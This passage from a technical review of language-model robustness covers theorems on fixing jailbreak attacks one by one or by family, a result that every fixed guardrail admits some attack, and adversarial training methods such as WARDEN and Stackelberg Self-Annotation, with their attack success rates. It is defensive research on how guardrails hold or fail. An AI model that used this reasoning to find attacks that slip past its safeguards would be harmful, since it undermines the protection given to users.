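The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$. For the $10^{102}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, with $\epsilon$ at 1%, about 24,000 rounds would give 99% confidence. But no tester can meet the condition on a set of that size when each fix covers a single prompt. If all those suffixes worked at first, a 1% chance of finding each one would mean finding $10^{100}$ of them in the first round, on average.

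A second theorem applies when each fix covers a whole family of attacks, and it is stated in terms of the number of families rather than the number of single attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into 10 equal families and each round tests one attack at random. Fixing the attacks one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average, while fixing them by family takes about 29. The difficulty is then to show that a fix covers its whole family.

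The other two conditions are also hard to verify. One successful retest proves little about a model whose answers vary randomly, and further training can weaken earlier protection. Majumdar and Chavan suggest requiring every update to block all attacks accepted so far and to let through a set of harmless prompts, so that an update cannot pass by blocking everything.

The theorem weakens when the attack set keeps growing, for example because the model accepts longer conversations. The defender eventually fixes each attack, but at every moment some other attack may still work, and an attacker needs only one. Fixes made after real incidents also come too late for the first victims.

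Majumdar and Chavan cite a 2026 result by Vassilev that, for any set of guardrails that is never updated, some attack gets past it. A filter that blocks every prompt would stop every attack, so the result must concern guardrails that let legitimate prompts through. It is compatible with certificates and with the coverage theorem for finite sets, because a guardrail can stop every attack in a limited set, as erase-and-check can for short suffixes, and still fail outside it. But if the repairs do cover a finite set completely, the final system cannot belong to a class of guardrails that each fail on at least one attack in that set.

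### Followers that choose a distribution

In some training methods, the follower chooses a distribution over data rather than writing prompts, and "worst-case" refers to that choice.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which builds on an existing method that perturbs the numerical representations of training prompts. The follower then gives more weight to training examples with high losses. A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, stops it from putting all the weight on one example. Suppose 10% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. With a divergence limit of 0.1 and no further penalty, the follower can raise the total weight of the high-loss examples to about 26%, so the worst-case average loss is about 0.26 instead of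 0.10.

This worst case covers only reweightings of the training examples, not new requests. The perturbations come from a gradient search, which may miss the most harmful ones. On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to one base method lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%. One version brought the rate on Llama-3-8B to 0%, but that model then handled only 65% of 40 simple harmless queries properly. The attack tests also used only 40 requests. If those are a random sample, zero successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7.2% for any one attack, at 95% confidence.

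*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in preference labels, which mark the better of two replies. For each pair, the model's preference gap is the reward it implicitly assigns to the better reply minus the reward it implicitly assigns to the other. The follower can shift the distribution of these gaps by an average distance of up to $\epsilon$. The worst case therefore covers noise in the preference data but not anything a user might type.

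Chu and colleagues show that, when the gaps can take any value, the follower lowers the average score by exactly $\epsilon$ for every policy. The robust objective then ranks policies in the same order as the ordinary one, so both select the same policy. The paper also claims that its policy has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$, while the regret of ordinary training can grow without limit. But it defines performance as an average over a given distribution of gaps, and that average does not depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has zero regret, which makes the $2\epsilon$ bound trivial and the claim about ordinary training false.

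The practical algorithm limits the range of the gaps, so it can behave differently from ordinary training. Using 2,000 human-labelled pairs, about a thirtieth of the usual number, it did well on general chat benchmarks.
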